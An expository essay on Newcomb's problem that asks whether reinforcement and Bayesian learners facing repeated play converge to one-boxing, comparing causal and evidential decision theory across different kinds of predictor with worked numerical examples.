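# Can learning from repeated experience resolve Newcomb's problem and similar paradoxes?

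## Newcomb's problem, two standard theories, and the claim about practice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose among its options. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. It belongs to a family of puzzles in which the payoff depends on someone's prediction of what the agent will do. In another, Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she expects him to pay her once he is safe in town. The standard theories of rational choice disagree about such cases or seem to do badly in them, and several people have proposed new theories in response. Other researchers think no new theory is needed, because an ordinary agent that faces the problem many times and learns from the results will come to choose well.

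### The problem

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and it keeps whatever it finds. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and nobody can now change the contents.

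| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked readers to imagine a being that had often correctly predicted their choices, and other people's choices in this same situation, and had never, as far as they knew, been wrong about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the problem as a clash between two principles that normally agree. One principle, dominance, is to take an option if it does better than its rival whatever the state of the world. Two-boxing does $1,000 better in either column of the table. The other principle is to maximise expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. An agent that takes one box will very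 probably find the million, and an agent that takes both will very probably leave with $1,000, so one-boxing has a much higher expected utility.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, blames fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus on the habit of discussing the problem in the abstract. He says that in a proper Newcomb problem, the agent must have time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes and must care only about the money from this one episode. The second condition, he adds, probably means that nobody may play twice. The claim about learning gives up this restriction, because it requires repeated play. Neal notes that J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 and found it foreign to the spirit of the problem.

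### What the two standard theories recommend

Evidential decision theory (EDT) turns the expected-utility argument into a general rule: choose the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's choosing it. Armendt gives the formula, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965:

V(A) = Σ P(Cᵢ | A) × V(A and Cᵢ)

Here A is an act, the Cᵢ are its possible consequences, and P(Cᵢ | A) is the probability of a consequence given that the agent does A. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for agents who take one box and agents who take both, and let dollars stand for utility. Then:

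V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

With R = 0.9, EDT values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. The two values are equal when 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, or R = 0.5005, so EDT favours one-boxing even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. If the million is reduced to $10,000, EDT still favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 0.55. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes, although EDT then values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do, and points out that many later writers assume a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time.

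The calculation implicitly assumes that the agent has no private knowledge that bears on the forecast, since otherwise R is the wrong number to use. Neal illustrates this with a game-show story from other philosophers, in which the predictor has asked one contestant a single question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty. The predictor may still be right 99 per cent of the time, but she learns nothing new about the box from her choice, so under EDT she should also take the extra $1,000. The assumption is harder to satisfy once an agent remembers past encounters with the predictor.

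Causal decision theory (CDT) has the agent choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In David Lewis's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the formula is:

U(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ and A)

Each Kᵢ is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The important difference from EDT is that P(Kᵢ) is not conditional on the act. In Newcomb's problem the relevant hypotheses are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. If the agent gives probability q to its being full:

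U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000 for every q, regardless of R. Defenders of one-boxing reply that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists usually grant this but answer that the problem rewards irrational people.

### What a new decision theory would be

People dissatisfied with both answers have proposed other theories. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. A good predictor has a model of the agent that computes more or less the same function, much as two working calculators far apart give the same sum. Such an agent cannot coherently suppose that its function returns "both boxes" while an accurate model of that function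 returned "one box". So it compares a full box alone with an empty box plus $1,000, and takes one box.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Soares count it among the ideas close to theirs. In this theory, the agent chooses one plan that covers every situation. The agent rates plans by the probabilities it held before observing anything, then follows the best one whatever it later observes.

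Academic philosophers have not generally accepted either proposal. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the functional decision theory paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he explains why he thinks the theory is wrong and also why philosophers have been slow to take it up.

All of these theories, old and new, are rules for making a choice based on beliefs. The agent's beliefs about the predictor are given at the start.

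### How an agent learns

An agent can acquire those beliefs by Bayesian updating. Suppose it gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the predictor is right nine times in ten and that the predictor is tossing a coin. It then sees three correct forecasts in a row. The probability of that run is 0.9³ = 0.729 with a skilled predictor and 0.125 with a coin-tosser, so by Bayes' rule the agent should now be about 85 per cent confident that the predictor is skilled. A Bayesian agent holds probabilities over hypotheses, updates them in this way and maximises expected utility. Its model class is the set of hypotheses to which it initially gives some probability, and it cannot learn anything outside that class. If the box's contents are unrelated to the agent's choice under every hypothesis in the class, no amount of evidence will teach the agent that the two are correlated.

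A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each choice in every situation the agent could face. An example is "take both boxes on the first round, and on every later round take one box with probability 4/5".

Some learners have no hypotheses about the predictor. A value-based learner, for example, uses reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. It estimates the average payoff of each act in each situation and comes to prefer the act with the highest estimate. Suppose it has taken one box three times, receiving $1,000,000 twice and nothing once, and both boxes twice, receiving $1,000 each time. It estimates about $667,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, so it leans towards taking one box without any view about why that pays more.

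Suppose the same learner had one-boxed only once and found the box empty. It would estimate the value of one-boxing at zero and that of two-boxing at $1,000. If it always chose the act that looked best, it might never discover that the empty box was bad luck. It therefore needs to explore by occasionally choosing an act that doesn't look best, in order to learn what it yields. Bayesian agents also need to explore. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that even AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent whose model class includes every computable environment, explores too little when it simply maximises expected utility, so the bias in its starting probabilities persists indefinitely. Adding an exploration component can reduce the problem.

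Finally, the agent has a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a payoff one round later. With a factor of 0.9, a million dollars next round counts as $900,000 now, and a million ten rounds away as about $349,000. All the later rounds together weigh nine times as much as the present one. With a factor of 0.99, they weigh ninety-nine times as much, so the agent has far more reason to spend a few rounds learning.

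### Kosoy's claim

Finnveden (2019), in *Formalising decision theory is hard*, observed that nobody had a formal theory that gave the right answer in all the standard puzzles. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the post that the whole approach was confused, both in academic philosophy and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed their theory. She wrote that people in both groups assume they can separate learning a model of the world from deciding what to do given the model. They skip the learning, assume a convenient type of model, such as a causal network, and then argue over CDT and EDT. But in her view, a type of model is meaningful only together with a procedure for learning models of that type.

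She applied this to Newcomb's problem. The agent assumes that the predictor behaves in a certain way, and a realistic agent must have learned that from somewhere. Learning normally takes repeated trials, so Kosoy considered the repeated game, where she claimed that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". She found this notable because such a learner looks like a causal decision theorist, in that it treats its own acts as free inputs to the world and works out what follows from them. It still takes one box because it comes to believe that doing so makes the money appear, a "causal" link in its learned model that is not physical causation.

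Her question about where the assumption comes from is fair, and Nozick's text supports it, since his readers trust the being because of its record. But that record is evidence of correct forecasts. The readers have not spent years collecting payoffs from the boxes, whereas the learner in Kosoy's argument learns from payoffs.

Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, agreed that learning and deciding belong together but doubted that treating them together would lead to good choices against every predictor. Another commenter objected that one can use a model that separates the two problems without believing that they are separate in reality, just as one can use calculus to compute the volume of a sphere without having an opinion on whether space is infinitely divisible. That seems right, and a decision theorist may study an agent whose beliefs are already settled. But the objection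 doesn't address Kosoy's point, which was about how an agent could come to hold the particular beliefs that the puzzle gives it.

One reply disputed the resemblance to CDT and held that the simpler kinds of reinforcement learning end up making EDT's choices in most or all situations. This is plausible because the average payoff in the rounds where the agent took one box is an estimate of the expected payoff conditional on taking one box, which is the quantity V in the evidential formula.

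Kosoy used "converges" to mean what happens as the discount factor approaches 1, not what happens after endless rounds at a fixed discount. She remarked that an agent that cares mostly about the next thousand years loses little if it does badly a million years from now. She also did not claim in 2019 that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle every puzzle. She thought some puzzles called for hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and that for others the agent would also need a way to bind itself in advance. She was unsure how to treat cooperation between agents that reason alike. She went further in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, saying that infra-Bayesianism, the theory she had since helped to build on such incomplete hypotheses, "basically solves all the paradoxes".

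A related argument had appeared on the same forum some years earlier, in a dispute over what AIXI would do. One participant said that AIXI, like any toy reinforcement learner, would quickly learn to take one box in the repeated game. If it faced the problem only once, described in English, he said, it would have to rely on what it had already learned about descriptions, acts and rewards. Such an agent could in principle arrive at any computable decision rule, including CDT and EDT, depending on its history and initial bias. His opponent replied that the repeated game was a different problem, and that in the real one the agent has excellent evidence that the contents are already fixed, so AIXI would take both boxes.

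The argument about computable rules weakens the claim as much as it supports it. If a learner can end up with any such rule, then learning does not in itself favour one-boxing, and the rule it learns depends entirely on its experiences.

### Three things the claim could mean

"Learning resolves Newcomb's problem" could be a claim about behaviour, namely that after enough rounds the agent does what pays best. A proof or simulation can establish this for a given learner and predictor without considering what the agent believes. The value-based learner above, for example, has no beliefs about predictors and may do very well.

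It could also mean that the agent ends up with true beliefs. This is more doubtful, even by Kosoy's own account. If the predictor filled the box beforehand, it is false that taking one box physically causes the money to be there. The agent's forecasts may still be excellent, because when it takes one box, it finds the million as often as it expects. It would be wrong only about what it would have found if it had chosen differently with the same boxes in front of it, which it never observes in any round.

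The claim could also be that practice reveals which choice is rational, which is the question philosophers dispute. Good results alone do not settle this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal decision theorist can say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition prompts a favourable prediction, but that the act of taking one box is still irrational. On that view, a successful learner has acquired a profitable habit. Payoffs from the repeated game cannot show whether this reply is correct, because it concerns the rationality of the single choice.

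### Three kinds of predictor

Even the modest claim about behaviour is incomplete without an account of how the predictor works. This hardly matters in the single game, where R sums up all the agent needs to know. But over many rounds, equally accurate predictors can reward quite different behaviour.

A choice-foreseeing predictor predicts the agent's actual choice with a fixed accuracy, regardless of the agent's past behavior or how it decides. This is the closest match to Nozick's being. It is a demanding assumption if the agent chooses at random, since Kosoy noted that perfect prediction would then require access to the agent's random draws.

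A record-reading predictor bases its prediction on what the agent did in earlier rounds. For example, it might fill the box whenever the agent took only one box in most of the last ten rounds. The agent's choice then causally affects what later boxes contain, but not what the present one contains. An agent that remembers its record and knows the predictor's method can work out what is in the present box.

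A policy-reading predictor knows the agent's probabilities of choosing each act but not which act the chance draw will select. Neal's example shows how far this is from foreseeing the act. Half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the 0.8 group and two-boxing for everyone else, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the box is full, so the forecast is certain to be right if she draws "one box" and wrong if she draws "both boxes". The predictor need not use a cut-off. Neal mentions a variant from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in which an agent that takes one box with probability p finds the million there with probability p.

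Suppose an agent's policy is to choose one box with probability 0.8, and it has done so in eight of the last ten rounds. This round, its random draw comes out "both boxes". A predictor that foresees the actual choice with high accuracy has most likely left the opaque box empty, in which case the agent gets $1,000. A predictor that uses the agent's record has filled the box, as has one that uses the agent's policy with a cut-off of one half, so with either of these the agent gets $1,001,000. If the agent had lowered its probability of choosing one box to 0.2 just before this round, the predictor that uses the record would still have filled the box, but the one that uses the policy would have left it empty.

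Kosoy's answer depends on the type of predictor. When Demski pressed her in the same discussion, she said that the agent will converge to one-boxing against a predictor that learns from the agent's past choices, and to two-boxing against one that analyses the agent's program and ignores its choices. She thought a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities was harder to deal with, because the agent can hardly discover from experience that the predictor works that way.

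## Repeated Newcomb's problem when the predictor foresees each choice

Kosoy's claim is easiest to defend when the predictor foresees each choice with the same accuracy R in every round, however the agent decides. The agent's choice in one round doesn't affect what the boxes hold in another, so it can't gain by building a reputation. If it learns to one-box, it must be because of the payoffs within single rounds.

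### Averaging past payoffs

Take a value-based learner and a predictor with R = 0.9. The learner keeps a running average for each act. After the nth try of an act, it moves that act's average towards the latest payoff:

new average = old average + (payoff − old average) / n

This gives the mean of the n payoffs. When the learner takes one box, nine rounds in ten pay $1,000,000 and the rest pay nothing, so the average tends to $900,000. When it takes both, nine rounds in ten pay $1,000 and the rest pay $1,001,000, so the average tends to $900 + $100,100 = $101,000. The learner therefore comes to prefer taking one box.

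The learner usually finds out quickly which act has the higher average payoff. After one try of each act, the averages are in the wrong order with probability 0.19. This falls to about 0.016 after three tries of each and below one in 100,000 after ten. Learning is much slower with a poor predictor. With R = 0.51, the averages tend to $510,000 and $491,000, but single payoffs vary around them by about half a million dollars, so the learner needs roughly 5,500 tries of each act before the gap is twice the statistical error.

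One unlucky empty box can still mislead a learner that never explores. If it tries each act only once before choosing by average payoff, then one time in ten it finds an empty box when it one-boxes. It never one-boxes again, because its average for one-boxing stays at $0 and its average for two-boxing can never fall below $1,000. A full box on the first try at two-boxing also misleads the learner, but this error corrects itself. The learner keeps taking both boxes and soon finds an empty one, which lowers its average for two-boxing.

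Exploration removes the danger but costs the learner money. If it chooses at random in one round out of twenty, it takes both boxes as an experiment in one round out of forty, which costs it about $20,000 a round on average. If it explores less and less often but never stops, the cost per round shrinks towards zero and both averages still settle at the right values.

All this depends on the predictor also foreseeing the agent's experiments. If it predicted only what the agent usually does, a habitual one-boxer would get $1,001,000 whenever it took both boxes. Predictors that know only the agent's probabilities therefore need separate treatment.

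### Doing what has worked

The two averages are EDT's values for the two acts, and this match doesn't depend on the particular payoffs. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) considers an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and follows the "law of effect", which means it repeats whatever acts were followed by high payoffs in similar problems. He shows that this procedure results in EDT. He calls the result trivial to prove but thinks it worth stating, partly because people often find this description of EDT surprising and because it helps explain how simple AI methods behave in such problems.

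A proof needs assumptions about the rounds and about the agent. The rounds must be alike, meaning that each outcome has the same chance given an act every time, whatever happened earlier. Payoffs must be bounded, and the agent must go on trying every act without end. Now collect all the rounds in which the agent did A. The average payoff in them is

Σ (share of those rounds with outcome Cᵢ) × V(A and Cᵢ)

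As the number of rounds grows, each share converges to P(Cᵢ | A) by the law of large numbers. The average therefore converges to Σ P(Cᵢ | A) × V(A and Cᵢ), which is Jeffrey's formula for V(A), so the act with the highest average is eventually the one with the highest V.

The argument doesn't rely on causes, because the agent counts outcomes only from the rounds in which it did A and doesn't consider what A would have yielded in the others. The most doubtful assumption is that the rounds are alike. If the predictor reacts to the agent's record, the chances of each outcome change as the agent learns, and the averages may not converge.

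*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) draws a related contrast between the data that EDT and CDT need. Records of what similar agents observed, chose and received in the same problem are enough for EDT. CDT needs interventional data, from cases in which something outside the situation sets the act. Nozick's readers know how well the being has predicted other people's choices, so if those people resemble them, they can estimate what EDT requires without having played.

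Repetition also gives evidential decision theorists a way to assign the conditional probabilities that Newcomb-like problems require. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) notes that the decision theory literature apparently contains no formal account of how to do this. In the repeated game, an agent can estimate these probabilities by counting how often each outcome followed each choice.

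### What a Bayesian agent has to consider possible

A numerical example shows how much a Bayesian agent's model class matters. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent maximises its expected payoff in the current round, without deliberately exploring.

Suppose the agent believes that the opaque box has some fixed chance of being full, whatever the agent does. It starts with a uniform prior, treating every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n rounds with k full boxes, Bayes' rule gives a probability p = (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next box is full. The agent values one-boxing at p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 more. It therefore takes both boxes in every round and always finds the opaque one empty.

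Meanwhile, the agent's forecasts become very good. In the first round it expects $501,000 and gets $1,000, but after a hundred empty boxes it expects only about $10,800. If someone forces it to take one box after ten empty ones, and it finds the million, it raises p from 1/12 to 2/13 for both acts and goes back to taking both boxes. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that Bayesian agents can become confidently wrong when the true environment lies outside their model class. Here the error is hard for the agent to notice because it concerns an act the agent never chooses.

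Now suppose the agent has two unknown chances to estimate that the opaque box contains the million, one for rounds in which it takes one box and one for rounds in which it takes both, with a separate uniform prior for each. In the first round it estimates both chances at 1/2, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000 and finds the opaque box empty. Its estimate for two-boxing falls to 1/3, which makes two-boxing worth about $334,000, while one-boxing is still worth $500,000. It therefore takes one box in the second round, finds the million, and keeps taking one box in every later round.

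An agent may also be undecided between these two pictures. Let q be its credence that the contents depend on its choice, with two separate chances, and 1 − q its credence that there is a single chance. It starts by taking both boxes. A run of n empty boxes has probability 1/(n + 1) under either hypothesis, so the run leaves q exactly where it was. The agent could take both boxes a thousand times and learn nothing about whether its choice matters. It does learn that two-boxing pays badly. With money in millions of dollars, its values after n empty boxes are:

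one box: q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/(n + 2)

both boxes: 1/(n + 2) + 0.001

It therefore tries one-boxing once q × (1/2 − 1/(n + 2)) exceeds 0.001. This requires q to be above 0.006 after one empty box and above 0.0024 after ten, and in the long run any q above 0.002 is enough. An agent with q = 0.0021 first one-boxes after 41 empty boxes. When it then finds a million, q rises to about 0.04, because that outcome had a probability of 1/2 if the contents depend on the choice and 1/43 if they do not. A second million raises q to 0.40 and a third to 0.88.

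The threshold of 0.002 applies to an agent that looks only one round ahead. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can instead plan to take one box once, keep one-boxing if the box is full, and otherwise return to two-boxing for good. After a long run of empty boxes, this plan beats permanent two-boxing if q is above roughly 0.00003. This threshold approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1. This is convergence in Kosoy's sense, and it shows why she wants agents that care about the distant future.

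The form of the hypothesis matters too. Suppose the agent gives a small credence to the more definite claim that the contents always match its choice. That claim predicts every empty box with certainty, so n empty boxes multiply its odds against the single-chance hypothesis by n + 1. Two-boxing alone is now informative. A credence of one in 10,000 grows past 0.001, which is now enough to make the agent try one box, after ten rounds. (A third hypothesis, that the box is always empty, would predict the same run equally well, so an agent that took it seriously would need longer.)

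### Taking one box as the cause of the money

The Bayesian agents that succeed all end up with the same sort of model, which predicts the contents of the box from the act and gives each act its own chance of producing a million. Lewis's formula for CDT works with hypotheses of this sort. If a causal decision theorist accepts the hypothesis that taking one box causes it to contain the million and taking both causes it to be empty, the formula recommends one-boxing, so a learner can follow CDT's rule exactly and still do what EDT advises.

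Kosoy pointed out this resemblance to CDT. The million reliably follows one act and not the other. Since nothing in the learner's model influences its acts, the model can represent this pattern only as a link from the act to the money.

By ordinary experimental standards, the agent can also show that its choice controls what is in the opaque box. The usual way to test whether one thing causes another is to vary the first at random and see whether the second changes. An exploring agent does this when it tosses a coin, takes one box on heads and both on tails, and finds the million only on heads. If an independent fair coin decided the contents, the probability of twenty rounds of perfect agreement between choice and contents would be about one in a million.

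But a randomised experiment is trustworthy only if the randomising device is connected with the result solely through the act it selects. A predictor that foresees the coin toss violates this condition, and it would foresee any other method the agent used to choose equally well. The agent therefore never obtains the interventional data that CDT needs, however much data it collects. To decide whether its causal belief is then a mistake that matters, we have to consider the single choice.

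The dispute over AIXI mentioned earlier involved a similar difficulty. Each environment in AIXI's model class is a program that receives the agent's acts as input and returns observations. One participant argued that such a program cannot represent the AIXI algorithm as the common cause of the forecast and the act. AIXI would therefore settle on simple physical programs in which the box is already full or already empty, and would take both boxes. The other participant replied that a program in which the contents match the act is longer only by a small constant, so limited evidence should be enough to select it.

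In a single game it is hard to see where that evidence would come from. In the repeated game, the reply is convincing once the record contains plenty of both acts. A program that ignores the act has to encode the contents of each box separately, which takes about one bit per round if the acts are random, while encoding the matching condition takes the same few bits however long the game lasts. A separate obstacle is that AIXI may explore too little to produce such a record.

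### The causal reasoner who refuses the lesson

One objection from the same forum discussions is that a causal decision theorist will not easily revise its picture of the world. If it takes both boxes and receives a payoff it didn't predict, it will conclude that someone lied to it about the game.

This is partly wrong about what a two-boxer experiences. An agent that knows the predictor is accurate, and knows it will take both boxes, expects $1,000 and receives it. The agent with the single uniform prior is badly surprised in the first round, but it too soon expects the opaque box to be empty. After that, a two-boxer is surprised only if it takes one box, by accident or as an experiment, and finds a million dollars.

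Suspecting a lie about the setup would not keep a causal reasoner two-boxing either. The obvious lie to suspect is that the contents were not settled in advance, and that someone fills the box after seeing the choice. A distrustful causal reasoner has this hypothesis in its model class. If the hypothesis is true, taking one box causes the million to be there, so CDT itself recommends one-boxing.

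An agent that trusts Nozick's description of the game is harder to persuade through experience. Suppose it believes that some earlier state of its own mind, or of the world, causes both the prediction and the choice. When it experiments with one-boxing and finds a million, it explains the result by saying that the predictor foresaw the experiment. This common-cause hypothesis predicts every round as accurately as the hypothesis that the choice causes the box's contents, so no record of play can favour one over the other.

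Let c be the agent's credence that its choice brings about the contents, with perfect reliability, and 1 − c its credence in the common cause. Let p be the probability, on the common-cause hypothesis, that the present box is already full. CDT then gives:

U(one box) = c × 1,000,000 + (1 − c) × p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = c × 1,000 + (1 − c) × (p × 1,000,000 + 1,000)

The terms in p cancel, and one-boxing is better if c is greater than 0.001. A causal decision theorist who assigns a probability of 1 in 500 to the causal link therefore takes one box from the first round, while one who assigns it 1 in 2,000 always takes both. No experiment could tell the two hypotheses apart, so neither theorist can learn anything from the game, and a higher discount factor makes no difference.

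This point seems to deserve more attention than the complaint about lying. The earlier Bayesian agents learned to one-box because their only alternative to the hypothesis that the prediction depends on their choice was that the two are independent, which the payoffs ruled out. The learners Kosoy had in mind cannot formulate the hypothesis that the choice and the prediction have a common cause, since nothing in their models causes the agent's acts. They succeed in this game partly because they lack that hypothesis, which a causal decision theorist takes to be true.

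### Learning from the act not taken

A learner can also fail to one-box if it counts the payoffs of acts it didn't take as experience. If the agent sees inside the opaque box at the end of a round, it knows what the other act would have paid with the same contents. After taking one box and finding $1,000,000, it can see that taking both would have paid $1,000 more. After taking both and receiving $1,000, it can see that taking only the opaque box would have paid nothing.

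Suppose the learner updates its average payoffs for both acts in every round, using the real payoff for the act it chose and the reconstructed payoff for the other. If the box has been full in a fraction f of all rounds, the averages are f × $1,000,000 for taking one box and f × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for taking both. These are CDT's values with f in place of the probability that the box is full. The learner therefore takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so f declines, but the average for two-boxing remains $1,000 higher.

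Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, states the general principle that learning signals containing only facts about what the agent did and received push it towards EDT, while signals that add counterfactual information push it towards CDT. He acknowledges that counterfactual payoffs may not be naturally available in Newcomb's problem, but says imagined ones would suffice.

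Suppose a learner has taken each act equally often against a perfect predictor, and counts an imagined payoff half as much as a real one. It averages about $667,000 for one-boxing and $334,000 for two-boxing, so it still favours one-boxing. At this point in its history, two-boxing comes out ahead only if an imagined payoff counts for more than 99.8 per cent of a real one. Imagined experience does push the agent towards two-boxing, as Casper's principle implies, but giving it moderate weight need not change what the agent does.

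How a learner is judged also depends on whether the rewards for untaken options count. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* points out that work on multi-armed bandits, a standard model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, defines these rewards and measures rationality by them. The paper's own theory uses only the reward the agent actually obtains. Over a hundred rounds with a perfect predictor, a constant one-boxer earns $100,000,000 and would have earned $100,000 more by taking both boxes with the same contents. A constant two-boxer earns $100,000 and, with the same contents, could not have done better in any round. Measured against untaken options, the two-boxer has therefore played perfectly, while the one-boxer has erred in every round.

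The reconstructed payoffs, however, rest partly on the assumption that the boxes' contents, which the agent sees, would have been the same had it chosen differently. No round tests this. An agent that filled in the missing payoff from its learned model would instead assume that taking both boxes would have left it with $1,000, and would keep one-boxing. Oesterheld's abstract begins with this point, that counterfactuals are untestable.

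*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a casino in which the chance of winning depends on which machine the player is inclined to choose. A learning agent notes its inclination and sometimes acts against it, which lets it estimate what each act pays given each inclination. It then chooses whichever act pays more given its current inclination. In Newcomb's problem, this method would defeat a predictor that reads only inclinations, because an agent inclined to take one box would find that taking both pays $1,001,000. If the predictor foresees the final act, however, an agent that overrides this inclination finds the opaque box empty. It therefore still learns to take one box, whereas an agent that calculates the other act's payoff from the contents of the opened box learns to take both.

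Oesterheld (2019) models reinforcement learning as an agent that chooses acts to maximise the score an overseer gives it afterwards. If the overseer scores acts by their expected value, the result may depend on the decision theory used to calculate the score as well as on the agent's own. An overseer that always scores two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing, given the same box contents, will train the agent to two-box, even if the agent learns only from the scores it receives.

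*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports something like this in a language model, though in a different game. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on stories in which it plays against a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. The copy's choice plays the role of the forecast in Newcomb's problem.

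For each story, the researchers sampled sixteen answers, graded each by its average score against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose twelve answers cooperate and four defect. Against the other fifteen, a cooperator averages about 0.47 points and a defector 1.6, so training favours defection, as it does in every mixed group. Yet a group of only cooperators would average 1 point and a group of only defectors 0. The grading compares acts with the rest of the group held fixed, much as an agent can compare its acts with the contents held fixed once the box is open.

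After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about attitudes to the two theories, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers chose a very simple set-up to produce the effect with few resources, and they do not claim to know how strong it would be in ordinary training. They also chose the grading rule. If they had scored each answer against a copy that gave the same answer, cooperation would have earned 1 point and defection nothing, so training would have favoured cooperation.

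## Repeated Newcomb's problem when the predictor judges by past choices

A predictor that keeps a record of the agent's past choices is easy to build, while one that foresees every choice, even those made by coin toss, would be very hard. The simplest record-keeping predictor fills the opaque box if the agent took one box in the previous round and otherwise leaves it empty.

### A thousand dollars now or a million next round

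Taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000 in the present round, whether the opaque box is full or empty. It also guarantees that the next box will be empty, which costs $1,000,000 one round later. If the discount factor is δ, one-boxing is better when

δ × 1,000,000 > 1,000, or δ > 0.001.

Rounds after the next one don't affect the comparison, because the box's contents two rounds from now depend only on the choice made next round. An agent fails this test only if it is almost indifferent to the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a full box in front of it, an agent that always takes one box can expect payoffs worth $10,000,000 today. If it takes both boxes once and then goes back to taking one, the payoffs are worth $9,101,000.

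The simple averaging learner, which did well against a predictor that foresees each choice, does badly when the predictor goes by its last choice. Suppose it takes one box with a steady probability p and credits each choice only with that round's payoff. The opaque box is full if the learner took one box last round, which has probability p whatever it chooses now. Its average payoffs therefore tend to p × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 more for two-boxing, so it drifts towards two-boxing and ends up finding the opaque box empty. To do better, it must also credit a choice with payoffs in later rounds. Kosoy's remark that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing doesn't hold for a learner that counts only immediate payoffs.

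### Longer records

A stricter predictor might fill the box only after an unbroken run of m one-box rounds. An agent that has just taken both boxes must then give up $1,000 in each of m rounds before it sees a million. One-boxing from now on is worth δᵐ × 1,000,000 / (1 − δ), and two-boxing from now on is worth 1,000 / (1 − δ). Building the record pays if δᵐ > 0.001, so the threshold rises with m:

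| One-box rounds required | Discount factor must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 |

An agent with a clean record will keep it if its discount factor is above 0.001, since the next million is one round away. If the factor is 0.3 and the predictor requires ten clean rounds, the agent would keep a clean record forever but would never repair it after one lapse.

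This is a problem for learners, which deliberately lapse to explore. If a habitual one-boxer experiments with taking both boxes in one round out of forty, it finds the box full 78 per cent of the time when the predictor requires ten consecutive rounds of one-boxing, and 8 per cent of the time when it requires a hundred. A beginner that chooses by a fair coin toss has a 1 in 1,024 chance of one-boxing throughout any given run of ten rounds, so it may play for a long time before it first finds the box full.

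A lenient predictor has the opposite weakness. Suppose it fills the box whenever the agent took one box in most of the last ten rounds. The agent can then repeat a cycle of six one-box rounds and four two-box rounds. Any ten consecutive rounds include six one-box rounds, so the box is always full, and the agent averages $1,000,400 a round, against $1,000,000 for constant one-boxing. The predictor always forecasts one-boxing, so it is right in only 60 per cent of rounds. A participant in a forum discussion pointed out that such predictors make the box likely to be full for a habitual one-boxer, whereas the being in Newcomb's problem must make it likely to be full for whoever takes one box on this occasion.

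### An ordinary investment

CDT and EDT give the same advice to an agent that remembers its record. The agent already knows from its record whether the present box is full, so its choice gives it no further evidence about that. EDT, like CDT, therefore counts two-boxing as worth $1,000 more in the present round. Both theories also count the choice's effect on the next box. This is ordinary physical causation, because the predictor sees the choice before deciding whether to fill that box.

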